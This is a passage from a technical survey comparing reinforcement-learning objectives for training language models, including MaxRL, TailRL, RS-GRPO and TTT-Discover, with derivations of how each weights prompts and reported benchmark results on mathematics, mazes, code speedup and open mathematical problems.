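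With 0/1 rewards, filtering does not introduce an attitude to risk, because a sample's chance of passing equals its average reward. If an unreliable test passes one program 60% of the time and another 30%, keeping every sample that passes doubles the odds of the first program relative to the second, just as linear weighting does.

Peters and Schaal overlooked this problem. They used an exponential transform to make rewards positive and required only that it preserve the order of rewards, reasoning that the best policy would then stay the same. Štrupl and colleagues gave a counterexample in which one action always gives a reward of 1, and another gives 2 with probability 1/3 and otherwise 0. The second action is worse, with an average reward of 2/3, but after replacing r with 3^r it averages 3.67 and the first averages 3. Peters and Schaal's claim holds for a fully flexible policy if each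 action has a fixed reward in each state, as in their robot problem. Štrupl and colleagues allowed only linear transforms in their proof.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, found the same failure in agents that learn from stored experience. These agents learn which actions preceded each level of reward, and at test time the user asks for a high reward. In the paper's simplest example, one action always gives a reward of 1, while another gives 1 half the time but averages −2.5. A third of the episodes with a reward of 1 used the second action, so an agent that imitates those episodes averages −0.17, however much data it has.

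They prove that an agent can reliably reproduce an outcome only if selecting for that outcome leaves the environment's probabilities unchanged. Selecting winning gambles breaks this condition, because in the selected data the gamble always wins. Paster and colleagues' solution, ESPER, groups episodes so that the group label contains no information about chance events in the environment. It then replaces each episode's reward with its group's average. The table shows each method's best performance, where 1 is the highest possible expected score. CQL is a standard method that estimates the value of each action.

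| Task | Imitation by reward | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four against a random opponent | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| The puzzle game 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

*Don't lie to your friends* (Eisenstein, Aghajani and colleagues, 2025) addresses a similar problem in language models. Eisenstein and colleagues trained copies of one model to answer factual questions together, where some copies could search Wikipedia or medical abstracts. The reward was the accuracy of the final answer minus a penalty for each search. A correct guess therefore scored higher than a correct answer found by searching, and ordinary filtering would have taught the model to guess. To avoid this, Eisenstein and colleagues averaged the reward over all attempts with the same sequence of actions, such as searching and then answering. They then chose the sequence with the highest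 average and trained the model to imitate the best attempt with that sequence.

The luck here comes from the model's own sampling, so training could in principle make the correct guess reliable for that one question. But the habit of guessing would carry over to questions where the guess is wrong. Averaging before selecting solves both versions of the problem if the designer can group attempts that reflect the same decision. Grouping is harder for long texts, because a model rarely writes the same one twice.

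### Comparisons with policy gradients

Xiong and colleagues tested how much accuracy a model loses when training ignores its incorrect answers. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on a collection of about 860,000 mathematics problems, sampling four answers per prompt. RAFT here means training the model to imitate all the correct answers. RAFT++ adds two standard features of PPO. One corrects for changes in the policy since it produced the samples, and the other limits the size of each update. The table shows average accuracy on three mathematics tests, estimated from 16 answers per problem.

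| Method | Qwen 7B (%) | Llama 3B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and −1 | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| REINFORCE without all-right or all-wrong prompts | 56.4 | 28.5 |

RAFT++ finished within a point of GRPO on both models. It learned faster at first, but its progress slowed after about 100 iterations and GRPO overtook it. By then the entropy of the RAFT++ policy had fallen sharply. Xiong and colleagues conclude that training on wrong answers helps maintain exploration. When they loosened the limit on how far an update could raise a token's probability, entropy stayed higher and RAFT++ did better late in training.

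Sampling noise probably explains part of the fall in entropy. When all four answers to a prompt are correct, GRPO makes no update, while RAFT++ still trains on all of them. On average, this should leave the policy unchanged. But a correct solution with a probability of 10% is missing from four samples 66% of the time, and each time, training shifts probability towards the solutions that appeared. Over many rounds, rare solutions can disappear by chance.

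Noise also seems to explain why plain REINFORCE did worse than GRPO. Most of the gap closed when Xiong and colleagues removed prompts on which all four answers were wrong. Removing them reduces the weight on hard prompts. With rewards of 1 and −1, the expected update on any prompt is 2∇p, and leaving out the all-wrong groups lowers the factor of 2 to about 1.03 at p = 0.01, so the improvement can't come from a curve that favours hard prompts. It more likely comes from dropping updates that make four wrong answers less likely without indicating a better one.

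Dividing by the standard deviation, the step that gives GRPO its arcsine curve, added little once the all-right and all-wrong prompts were removed. This supports Davis and Recht's doubts about the curve's importance, at least for single-answer accuracy with four samples per prompt. With so few samples, the curves differ much less on hard prompts than their idealized formulas suggest, so the experiment is a weak test of how well log p would work with more samples per prompt.

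## Maximizing the log-probability of success

A proper test of log p needs more than the four samples per prompt that Xiong and colleagues drew. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used up to 128 samples per prompt on mazes and mathematics, and over a thousand in image classification. The paper derives its method, MaxRL, by writing log p as a combination of pass@k objectives.

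### A mixture of every pass@k

The derivation starts from a standard series, −log(1 − q) = q + q²/2 + q³/3 + …. If q is the chance that one sample fails, 1 − p, this becomes

log p = −Σ (1 − p)^k/k, summed over k = 1, 2, 3, ….

The term (1 − p)^k is 1 − pass@k, so differentiating gives

∇log p = ∇pass@1 + (1/2)∇pass@2 + (1/3)∇pass@3 + ….

Ordinary training on expected reward keeps only the first term of the series, so it gives every prompt a weight of 1, whether p is 0.01 or 0.5. In the full series, the pass@k term adds (1 − p)^(k−1) to a prompt's weight. These contributions add up to 1/p, which is 100 at p = 0.01 and 2 at p = 0.5. The first term therefore supplies a hundredth of the full weight at p = 0.01 and half of it at p = 0.5.

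Stopping after T terms gives a weight of [1 − (1 − p)^T]/p. Davis and Recht found the same weight for averaging over the successes among T samples, and their finite-sample objective is the sum of pass@k/k for k from 1 to T.

### Dividing by the number of successes

With a one-line change to the code, MaxRL divides the summed gradients of the correct answers by the number of correct answers instead of the number of samples, N.

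Drawing more samples makes a plain policy gradient's estimate less noisy without changing the objective, but in MaxRL each extra sample also adds another pass@k term to the objective. The weight of a prompt with p = 0.01 rises from 14 with 16 samples to 72 with 128. Raising the number of samples to reduce noise therefore also shifts the training towards hard prompts.

The working version subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by that average, whereas GRPO divides by the standard deviation. It skips prompts for which none of the group's answers is correct, which lowers the order of the objective from N to N − 1. The weights of 14 and 72 account for this. The table shows the credit for each correct and each wrong answer in a group of 16.

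| Correct answers in the group | Average subtracted only | GRPO | MaxRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 / −0.06 | 3.9 / −0.26 | 15 / −1 |
| 8 | 0.50 / −0.50 | 1 / −1 | 1 / −1 |
| 15 | 0.06 / −0.94 | 0.26 / −3.9 | 0.07 / −1 |

GRPO reacts as strongly to a single failure among 15 successes as to a single success among 15 failures. Tajwar and colleagues suspect that this emphasis on nearly solved prompts contributes to the loss of pass@k under GRPO, but they leave the question to later work.

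### The case for the logarithm

Davis and Recht objected that log p corresponds to ordinary maximum-likelihood training only if a question has a single correct answer. Tajwar and colleagues treat only the final answer as the model's output. They treat the reasoning before it as a hidden variable, so p is the total probability of all the reasoning that ends in the right answer. Log p is then the log-likelihood of the right answer, which is what image classifiers are trained to maximize with cross-entropy loss. In their view, people use expected reward for such tasks only because they can't differentiate through the sampling.

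This answers the objection for a mathematics problem with one numerical answer. A programming task has many correct outputs, so the argument works there only if we count them all as the same answer.

They also list the known advantages of cross-entropy, among them that only the true probabilities minimize it. When the right answer is certain, its true probability is 1, which also maximizes plain p, so this advantage matters mainly when the model can't tell which answer is right. In the earlier example with answers A and B, the model trained on log p was right 52% of the time instead of 60%. But its probabilities are accurate, so a majority vote over many samples would nearly always pick A, the more common answer, and be right about 60% of the time.

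Tajwar and colleagues acknowledge that cross-entropy can overfit and that other losses are preferable in some settings because it is unbounded. The statistical argument is therefore inconclusive, and the case for the logarithm depends mostly on how well the trained models perform.

### How MaxRL performed

A classifier's probabilities can be computed without sampling, so the image-classification test could include exact training on log p, which is cross-entropy training, for comparison. A network with random initial weights picks the right one of 1,000 classes about 0.1% of the time. The plain policy gradient made no visible progress from this start, while MaxRL came close to cross-entropy training with 1,024 or more samples per image. GRPO improved but stayed behind, as did training on √p, whose weight grows more slowly as prompts get harder. This test is an extreme case, because language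 models rarely begin reinforcement learning with so little ability.

The next test used a 3-million-parameter network that solves mazes written as text, and the one after it used SmolLM2-360M-Instruct, a small language model, on grade-school math problems from GSM8K. Both sets of runs in the table drew 128 samples per prompt. RLOO is a plain policy gradient that subtracts the average reward of the other samples from each sample's reward, and the pass@16 row uses Walder and Karkhanis's method.

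| Training | Maze pass@1 (%) | Maze pass@256 (%) | GSM8K pass@1 (%) | GSM8K pass@1024 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | – | – | 27.5 | 48.5 |
| GRPO | 39.6 | 43.0 | 29.3 | 48.8 |
| GRPO with entropy bonus | 47.2 | 54.0 | 31.1 | 51.6 |
| pass@16 | 74.5 | 77.9 | 30.7 | 75.9 |
| MaxRL | 84.4 | 94.3 | 33.2 | 83.4 |

MaxRL beat pass@16 training even on pass@16, by 92.2% to 76.7% on mazes and 60.3% to 53.6% on GSM8K. This may be because the two methods weight prompts differently. Pass@16 training gives a prompt with p = 0.5 a weight of 0.0005, so the model almost stops learning from it, while MaxRL gives it a weight of 2. MaxRL also gives more weight to a prompt with p = 0.01, a weight of 72 rather than 14.

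In a separate set of maze runs with larger batches, MaxRL with 4 samples per prompt did better than RLOO with 128, and MaxRL with 16 did better than GRPO with 128. On GSM8K, GRPO and RLOO reached their best pass@1 after about 10 passes through the data, and MaxRL overtook them only after about 30. By the end, the models trained with GRPO and RLOO solved most training problems either every time or never, while MaxRL's success rates were still spread over the whole range.

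The largest runs trained Qwen3 base models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems, with 16 samples per prompt. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on all four main test sets. Its pass@k was higher than both the base model's and the GRPO model's in 7 of the 8 combinations of model and test set.

The advertised 20-fold gain in test-time efficiency comes from these models. It is the ratio of the number of answers each model needs to reach the same pass@k score, assuming a perfect checker picks out a correct one. GRPO needed 2.3 to 19.2 times as many answers as MaxRL on the main test sets, and up to 20.5 times as many on four others. Such ratios can make a moderate gain look enormous, because pass@k curves flatten as k grows. On GSM8K, MaxRL's pass@16 is above GRPO's pass@1024, which counts as a gain of at least 64-fold even though their pass@1 scores differ by only 4 points.

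MaxRL's advantage is smaller without a checker. Under majority voting, the 4-billion-parameter MaxRL model beat GRPO on all five test sets, but by only 1.5 to 3.4 points on four of them. On each of the two AIME competition sets, the margin was one problem out of 30. On BeyondAIME, a harder set, MaxRL scored 14% and GRPO scored 7%.

### Extending the logarithm to graded rewards

MaxRL needs rewards of 0 and 1. Several of the same researchers removed this restriction a few months later. Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, start from the fact that any threshold turns a graded reward into a success or a failure. If G(t) is again the chance that the reward exceeds t, the expected reward is ∫ G(t) dt for rewards between 0 and 1. Their method, TailRL, maximizes

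∫ log G(t) dt,

the average log-probability of exceeding a threshold drawn at random between 0 and 1.

Expanding the logarithm as a series at every threshold gives a counterpart to the pass@k mixture. The expected best of k rewards is ∫ [1 − (1 − G(t))^k] dt, so the gradient of the TailRL objective is the gradient of the expected best-of-1 reward, plus half the gradient for best-of-2, a third of the gradient for best-of-3, and so on. When rewards are 0 or 1, every threshold defines the same event and TailRL reduces to MaxRL.

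The logarithm here serves as Yaari's curve h. Its slope, 1/G(t), is largest at reward levels that the policy rarely reaches, so TailRL is risk-seeking.

TailRL estimates the gradient by dividing one unit of credit at each threshold equally among the samples that exceed it. Suppose four answers score 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 1. All four share the credit for thresholds up to 0.2, so each gets 0.2/4 = 0.05. The top three share the credit from 0.2 to 0.5, which gives each another 0.10. The top two share the credit from 0.5 to 0.6, which gives each another 0.05, and the best answer gets all of the remaining 0.40.

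| Reward | TailRL credit | TailRL credit minus average | Ordinary credit minus average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.05 | −0.20 | −0.094 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | −0.10 | −0.019 |
| 0.6 | 0.20 | −0.05 | 0.006 |
| 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.106 |

The answer that scores 0.6 is slightly better than average, so ordinary training makes it a little more likely. TailRL makes it less likely because the same group contains a much better answer.

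Ramasubramanian and colleagues draw thresholds uniformly, but they prove that giving some thresholds more weight than others is equivalent to transforming the reward. If threshold t has weight w(t), with the weights integrating to 1, the objective equals uniform TailRL on the reward F(r) = ∫₀^r w(t) dt. For example, weighting thresholds by 2t is equivalent to squaring the rewards. So although TailRL adds no setting of its own, the choice of reward scale still matters. Adding a constant to every reward changes nothing, which suits Bradley–Terry rewards, but a nonlinear transformation changes what the model learns.

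The method also assumes that each response has a fixed reward. If the reward is random, TailRL can favour gambles, as exponential weighting does. In the earlier choice between a sure 0.6 and a 30% chance of 1, with 16 samples per prompt, the TailRL objective is −1.33 for always playing safe and −1.20 for always gambling. The gamble scores higher even though its average reward is half as large.

### Boxes, mazes, clicks and faster code

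Ramasubramanian and colleagues first trained a network to draw a box around an object in a photograph, with the overlap between its box and the true one as the reward. The network could choose among 6.25 million boxes, few enough to compute the TailRL objective exactly. Trained on the exact objective, it did at least as well as networks that learned directly from the true coordinates. When the objective was estimated from 16 sampled boxes per image, TailRL beat GRPO and RLOO with 1,024. Walder and Karkhanis's best-of-k training matched TailRL on the best of 1,024 boxes but was clearly worse on single predictions.

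In the maze test, the reward depended on how close a path came to the goal and how short it was. The researchers varied how often the starting model found a shortest path, from about 1% of attempts down to 0.01%. TailRL, GRPO and RLOO performed similarly near 1%, but only TailRL and best-of-k training improved reliably near 0.01%, where TailRL reached the higher pass@1. At 0.01%, a group of 16 attempts almost never contains a shortest path, so much of TailRL's early learning must come from its emphasis on the best partial attempts.

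For interface grounding, Qwen2.5-VL models with 3 and 7 billion parameters learned to click on the part of a screenshot that an instruction described. TailRL and RLOO had similar pass@1. With more attempts, TailRL kept improving while RLOO levelled off early, so TailRL matched RLOO's pass@1024 with 8 clicks for the smaller model and 4 for the larger. These 128-fold and 256-fold reductions have the same weakness as MaxRL's 20-fold figure. GRPO is a poor baseline here because its pass@1024 was lower than TailRL's pass@1.

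The code experiment trained Qwen3-1.7B to make slow C++ programs faster. A program that failed any test received a reward of 0, and a correct one received a reward equal to its speedup, so copying the input gave a reward of 1. Before training, 74.4% of the outputs were wrong, 23.5% were correct but no faster, and 2.1% were correct and faster. GRPO and RLOO both learned to copy. More than 98% of their programs were correct, but even the best of 1,024 was on average no faster than the original. TailRL reached an average reward of 2.92 in training and an average best-of-1,024 speedup of 7.7 on held-out programs.

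TailRL did not sacrifice average reward for a better tail. Its average was nearly three times what copying earns, so it beat RLOO, which had got stuck, on the quantity that RLOO maximizes. MaxRL's higher pass@1 on GSM8K fits the same pattern, and both results support Davis and Recht's guess that the choice of curve might matter through the course of training.

### Between expected reward and the logarithm

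These comparisons don't show that the logarithm is the best curve. *RL2ML* (Zheng, 2026) studies a continuous range of objectives whose weight on a prompt is p^(−γ). Setting γ to 0 gives expected reward, 1/2 gives √p up to a constant factor, and 1 gives log p. Like MaxRL, each has a finite version that can be estimated without bias from N samples. All of these are mixtures of pass@k, with a weight of 1/k on pass@k at γ = 1 and equal weights on every pass@k up to k = N at γ = 2.

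The last column of the table gives the size of the update from a group with one correct answer in 16, on a scale where the update from a group with 16 correct answers has size 1. In both cases, the update is this size times the average gradient of the correct answers.

| γ | Weight at p = 0.01 | Weight at p = 0.5 | Update from 1 success in 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (expected reward) | 1 | 1 | 0.06 |
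| 0.5 | 10 | 1.4 | 0.28 |
| 1 (log p) | 100 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 4 | 8.5 |

At γ = 1, a group with one success moves the model as far as a group with 16, but its update relies on a single correct answer instead of an average over 16. The variance from the random choice of correct answers is therefore 16 times as large. Above γ = 1, the noisiest groups produce the largest updates.

An objective can look better merely because it produces larger steps, so Zheng compares objectives over one small update of fixed length. Expected reward then raises pass@1 the most, because its gradient is by definition the direction in which average p rises fastest. MaxRL's advantage on pass@1 must therefore build up over many updates, which is consistent with its slow start on GSM8K. For other measures of success, Zheng derives conditions under which a γ somewhat below 1 beats the logarithm, even ignoring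 noise. The best γ depends on the measure, how easily each prompt's success rate changes, and the number of samples.

### What the emphasis on hard prompts costs

Noise is the most direct drawback. Tajwar and colleagues found that maze runs with 4 samples per prompt could collapse when batches were small, possibly because of noise. They used batches of 256 mazes to compare different numbers of samples.

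MaxRL skips prompts that the model can never solve, so they waste only the computing time spent on sampling. But like pass@k training, it can't help the model begin to solve them, which Tajwar and colleagues list as a limitation.

Mislabelled prompts are more worrying. Suppose the recorded answer to a problem is wrong and the model gives it in 1% of samples. With 128 samples, MaxRL pushes the model towards that wrong answer 72 times as hard as expected reward would. The weight depends only on p, so a mislabelled prompt gets the same weight as a hard one with the same p. A checker that accepts a rare wrong answer causes the same problem.

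The extra weight can also lower pass@1 when improving some prompts hurts others. In the earlier example, 10% of prompts were hard and improving them hurt the rest. With 16 samples, MaxRL's weights make the weighted average agreement −0.65, so a small update would reduce pass@1. In the experiments, the loss was mostly temporary. The 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with MaxRL had a lower pass@1 than the one trained with GRPO at first, but ended up ahead.

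On code, TailRL's programs still failed their tests more often than those of GRPO and RLOO at the end of the run, even though their average reward was higher. Someone who can test many candidates will happily accept that, but for someone who runs a single untested program, the chance that it doesn't work matters more than the average speedup.

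## Exponential reward weighting for reasoning and discovery

In some tasks only the best result matters. In *Deep symbolic regression*, Petersen, Mundhenk and colleagues (2019) trained a small neural network to write formulas that fit a set of data points. One correct formula is enough, however bad the other attempts are, so they maximized the average reward of the top fraction ε of the network's formulas rather than of all of them. This is CVaR applied to the best outcomes instead of the worst. The gradient is the same as for ordinary CVaR, except that it uses only the formulas above a reward threshold rather than below it.

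On 12 standard test formulas, with 100 runs each, the top-fraction method recovered the exact formula 83.6% of the time. The same network trained on average reward recovered it 46.7% of the time, and Eureqa, the leading commercial program, did so 73.9% of the time. When the target was √x, training on average reward produced a higher average reward, but the top-fraction method found better formulas.

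The method also still recovered formulas when Petersen and colleagues added random noise to the rewards. But the noise was equally large for every formula, so no formula was more likely than another to get a large boost from luck. The test therefore doesn't show that the method resists the preference for more variable rewards that filtering can create.

Learning from the top fraction discards the rest of each batch. Exponential weights favour the best samples more gradually, and every sample still contributes.

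### RS-GRPO

*Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applies the entropic objective to mathematical reasoning. This objective is the certainty equivalent under exponential utility. The paper's method, RS-GRPO, changes only the credit that each answer in a group receives.

The gradient of the entropic objective gives an answer with reward r a credit of exp(λr)/(λE[exp(λr)]). Subtracting 1/λ from every credit leaves the average gradient unchanged. Replacing the expectation with the average over a group of N answers gives

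A_i = (1/λ) · [exp(λr_i) / ((1/N) Σ exp(λr_j)) − 1].

For small λ, exp(λr) is about 1 + λr, and the credit becomes the reward minus the group average. The table shows the credits for a group of four answers.

| Reward | Average reward (λ → 0) | λ = 2 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.45 | −0.35 | −0.24 | −0.12 |
| 0.2 | −0.25 | −0.27 | −0.22 | −0.12 |
| 0.6 | +0.15 | 0.00 | −0.09 | −0.11 |
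| 1 | +0.55 | +0.62 | +0.54 | +0.35 |

At λ = 4 the answer that scores 0.6 gets negative credit even though it is better than average, as happened with TailRL. At λ = 8 the three lower answers get almost the same credit, well below that of the best answer.

### Escaping a good but inferior answer

Jiang and colleagues tested the idea on a problem with 100 actions, each with a fixed reward. The best action had a reward of 1.0, but the policy started concentrated around another with a reward of 0.6. With λ below 4 the policy settled on the 0.6 action, and with λ of 4 or more it reached the best one. Because the rewards are fixed, the ideal policy is the same for every λ, so the difference came from how the curve changed the path that training took.

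A smaller example shows why. Suppose three actions have rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0, and the policy chooses them with probabilities of 1%, 90% and 9%. The average reward is 0.55. The middle action beats that average by a ninth as much as the best action does, but the policy chooses it 90 times as often, so the update pushes it up ten times as strongly overall. An ordinary gradient step therefore makes the best action less likely. The same is true at λ = 2, but at λ = 4 the best action becomes more likely.

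Jiang and colleagues prove that an ordinary step can have this effect whenever some action's reward lies between the best and the worst. They also prove that any λ of at least (1/Δ) log(1/π*) prevents it, where Δ is the reward gap between the best and second-best actions and π* is the current probability of the best action. This threshold is 11.5 in the example, so the guarantee is conservative.

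Their last result is that progress slows when λ becomes too large. In the example, a small step at λ = 50 raises the best action's probability less than half as much as one at λ = 20. The slowdown comes from the factor 1/λ in the credit, so a higher learning rate could compensate for it.

All three results assume exact averages over every action. In a real batch, an answer the model never samples gets no credit, whatever the value of λ.

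### Results on mathematics

The mathematics experiments used rewards of 0 and 1, for which a curve applied to individual rewards has no effect beyond rescaling. RS-GRPO still changes the training because it takes a logarithm for each prompt separately. If the model solves a prompt with probability p, the objective is

(1/λ) log(1 + (e^λ − 1)p),

a concave function of p. Its slope is the weight on the prompt:

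| Objective | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RS-GRPO, λ = 2 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 0.76 | 0.47 |
| RS-GRPO, λ = 8 | 12 | 1.2 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| pass@4 | 3.9 | 2.9 | 0.50 | 0.004 |

For large λ, the weight approaches 1/(λp), which is MaxRL's weight divided by λ. At λ = 2, RS-GRPO emphasises hard prompts about as much as pass@4 training does, but keeps learning from easy ones. Jiang and colleagues credit this for its better single-answer accuracy.

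They trained five models and tested them on six sets of competition problems. The table gives average percentages for four of the runs. The GRPO baseline leaves out the division by the standard deviation, so it maximizes average reward. The middle columns show results for Chen and colleagues' pass@k training with k = 4.

| Model and training set | GRPO pass@1 | pass@32 | Pass@k training pass@1 | pass@32 | RS-GRPO pass@1 | pass@32 |
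|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DeepMath | 21.4 | 37.5 | 20.9 | 41.2 | 21.3 | 42.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DeepMath | 26.6 | 45.3 | 26.3 | 49.8 | 28.6 | 48.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO | 24.5 | 40.0 | 24.4 | 45.8 | 26.4 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, MATH | 27.7 | 48.1 | – | – | 30.3 | 53.1 |

RS-GRPO raised pass@32 by 3 to 5 points in these runs, and pass@1 rose or stayed level. On the 7-billion-parameter model, pass@k training gave a higher pass@32 and RS-GRPO gave a higher pass@1, as one would expect from the weights. Five of the six test sets contain only 30 or 40 problems, so differences of a point or two in these averages mean little.

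Walder and Karkhanis's method did worse here than in their own experiments. On the smallest model it scored 16.7% on pass@1 and 36.6% on pass@32, both below GRPO's scores. Jiang and colleagues blame the lack of negative credit for wrong answers, which they say made the policy lose its randomness quickly.

With up to 1,024 attempts per problem, RS-GRPO outperformed the untrained versions of three models, but not of Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B. It also produced more distinct final answers than GRPO. Competition problems normally have only one right answer, so the extra answers would be wrong and aren't evidence that RS-GRPO's correct solutions were more varied.

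Jiang and colleagues also tried varying λ during training, for example by starting high and lowering it or by using larger values on harder prompts. None of these schedules gave a better pass@1 than a constant λ of 2.

### TTT-Discover

A constant λ works less well when rewards are graded and improvements shrink as the search goes on. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*. Their method, TTT-Discover, trains a language model on a single open problem, the only one it has to solve, and outputs the best solution it finds along the way. A typical reward is the inverse of a program's running time. Cutting a record from 2,000 to 1,900 microseconds may take a breakthrough but barely changes that reward.

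Each run has 50 training steps. In every step the model, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, makes 512 attempts in eight groups of 64, and each group starts from the same earlier solution. For every group, TTT-Discover calculates the share of the exponential weight that each attempt would receive,

q_n = exp(λr_n) / Σ exp(λr_m),

and raises λ until the KL divergence of these shares from equal shares, Σ q_n log(N·q_n), reaches log 2. Dividing all the weight equally among half the attempts would give the same divergence.

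For the four rewards in the RS-GRPO example, this rule gives a λ of about 3.8. For rewards of 0.90, 0.92, 0.96 and 1.00, it would give a λ of about 38 and the same shares. Adding a constant to every reward or changing the units doesn't change the shares, which solves the problem of choosing λ for an unfamiliar reward scale. The rule also limits the influence of a single lucky attempt. If 63 attempts score 0 and one succeeds, the success gets 31% of the weight, however high its reward. TTT-Discover also drops the factor 1/λ from the credit, so a larger λ doesn't shrink the updates.

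A drawback is that λ keeps rising when attempts differ only by measurement noise, until the noise determines the weights. Program timings are noisy, so this could happen once a search stalls. Rewards of 0 and 1 always differ by 1, which may be why adapting λ didn't help Jiang and colleagues.

### Building on earlier solutions

TTT-Discover keeps an archive of up to about 1,000 solutions. It starts new attempts from the solutions with the highest

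Q(s) + c·R·P(s)·√(1 + T)/(1 + n(s)).

Q(s) is the best reward that any attempt starting from s has achieved, or the reward of s itself if nothing has started from it yet. P(s) is larger for solutions that rank higher in the archive, and R is the range of rewards in the archive. T is the total number of starting points used so far, n(s) is the number of times s or its descendants have served as one, and c sets how much the search explores. The second term therefore makes the search more likely to pick solutions it has rarely started from.

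Similar formulas in game-playing programs such as AlphaZero use a move's average result. Using the best result instead makes the search itself risk-seeking, separately from the training objective.

### Records and their margins

One test was the Erdős minimum overlap problem, posed in 1955. We divide the numbers from 1 to 2n into two sets of equal size, A and B, and for each k count the pairs with a in A, b in B and a − b = k. The question is how small the largest count can be, as a fraction of n, when n is very large. Any valid construction proves an upper bound. The best human bound was 0.380927, and Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which searches with models it doesn't train, had lowered it to 0.380924. TTT-Discover lowered it further to 0.380876. The best known lower bound is 0.379005, so the total improvement on the human bound was less than 3% of the remaining gap.

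Sampling 25,600 independent attempts from gpt-oss-120b without further training gave 0.380906, which also beat AlphaEvolve. More than a third of TTT-Discover's improvement over AlphaEvolve was therefore possible without that training or earlier solutions to build on. On two related inequalities, TTT-Discover set a record on one and fell short of the record on the other. It matched the best known results for packing circles into a square.

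The largest gains came from writing fast code for graphics processors. On an operation used by the protein-structure program AlphaFold, TTT-Discover's code took 12% to 51% less time than the best human competition entry, depending on the processor. The competition's organizers found that the code used the same general strategy as the best human entries but carried it out better. They warned that its reduced numerical precision, which the rules allowed, could cause instability in full workloads. On a second operation, TTT-Discover's code was no faster than the best human entry.

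TTT-Discover's programs would have come first in two past AtCoder programming contests. In one, TTT-Discover started from a program that would have placed fifth and ended 65 points ahead of the human winner, with both scores near 567,000. On a benchmark for removing noise from measurements of gene activity in single cells, it scored 0.71 and 0.73 on two datasets, compared with 0.64 on both for the best existing method. OpenEvolve, which searches with the same model but doesn't train it, scored 0.70 and 0.71. The biologist who reviewed the result cautioned that better benchmark scores may not lead to new biological insights.

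A typical run cost about $500.

### How much the objective contributed

Yuksekgonul and colleagues separated the effects of training and search on the AlphaFold operation. Each figure is the running time, in microseconds on an H100 processor, of the best code from one run. The best human entry took 1,371 microseconds.

| Training objective | Starting point | Best time |
|---|---|---|
| Entropic, adaptive λ | Archive formula | 1,203 |
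| Entropic, λ = 2 | Archive formula | 1,484 |
| Average reward | Archive formula | 1,986 |
| No training | Archive formula | 2,061 |
| Entropic, adaptive λ | Simpler reuse rule | 1,329 |
| Entropic, adaptive λ | From scratch | 5,274 |
| Average reward | From scratch | 5,329 |
| No training | From scratch | 5,352 |

Reusing solutions made the biggest difference, cutting the time from 5,352 to 2,061 without any training. From there, training on average reward cut the time by only about 4%, while training with the entropic objective and an adaptive λ cut it by 42%. When every attempt started from scratch, the choice of objective hardly mattered.

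This is good evidence that the adaptive objective helps, but it is less clear that attitude to risk is the reason. The adaptive λ also rescales the rewards in each group, which keeps small improvements from being outweighed by the KL penalty. A run that maximized average reward, with rewards standardized within each group, would separate the two effects. The figures also come from single runs on one task, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues note that more tuning might have improved the weaker versions.

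### Adding uncertainty and curiosity

Two later methods are designed to keep TTT-Discover from settling on one kind of solution too early. In *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery*, Riaz, Umer and colleagues (2026) sorted valid programs into families by the technique they used. In their runs, one family made up 82% to 93% of TTT-Discover's valid programs by the end. TTT-Discover already uses the entropic objective, so the paper's explanation, that training on average reward penalizes uncertain attempts, can't explain this result. In *CURIO*, Feng, Yu and colleagues (2026) instead suspect that exponential weights may cause the model to abandon a direction that scores badly now but could lead to better solutions.

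The second explanation fits the mathematics better, because the optimum of the entropic objective is still to give the best solution every time. A larger λ helps a rare good solution become more common, but it doesn't reward the model for keeping alternatives.

Riaz and colleagues trained five small sets of added weights on top of one frozen model and gave a bonus to attempts on which the five versions disagreed. An extra term in the objective kept the versions from becoming identical. Several families survived on all four tasks, and the best reward rose slightly on three of them. But each result comes from one run of 384 attempts with an 8-billion-parameter model. On the Erdős problem, both methods ended with bounds of about 0.382, worse than the old human record, so the experiment provides little evidence about searches near a record.

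CURIO trains a second network to predict how the language model's internal state will change with each token. It gives a larger bonus where the prediction is poor, but only for tokens that weren't the model's first choice. Feng and colleagues compared it with their own runs of TTT-Discover, using up to 25,600 attempts and averaging three runs. With a 235-billion-parameter model, CURIO improved the average Erdős bound from 0.380918 to 0.380880 and raised the score on a matrix-construction task from 0.78 to 0.93. At every model size, it did better on five of the six mathematical tasks and tied on circle packing.

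Feng and colleagues do not report how much results varied between runs, and for most tasks they chose the strength of the bonus by testing on those same tasks. Their 8-billion-parameter TTT-Discover runs averaged 0.380995 on the Erdős problem, while Yuksekgonul and colleagues had reported 0.380932 for a model of that size. CURIO's average was also 0.380932, so differences between runs or implementations could be as large as CURIO's gain. The evidence that CURIO's programs were more varied is also weak, because the measure compares their length, number of lines and characters.

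Their results also show that training doesn't always beat search. With an 8-billion-parameter model, a search method that left the model unchanged scored 0.70 and 0.71 on the two cell datasets, while TTT-Discover scored 0.68 and 0.65.

### Records since January 2026

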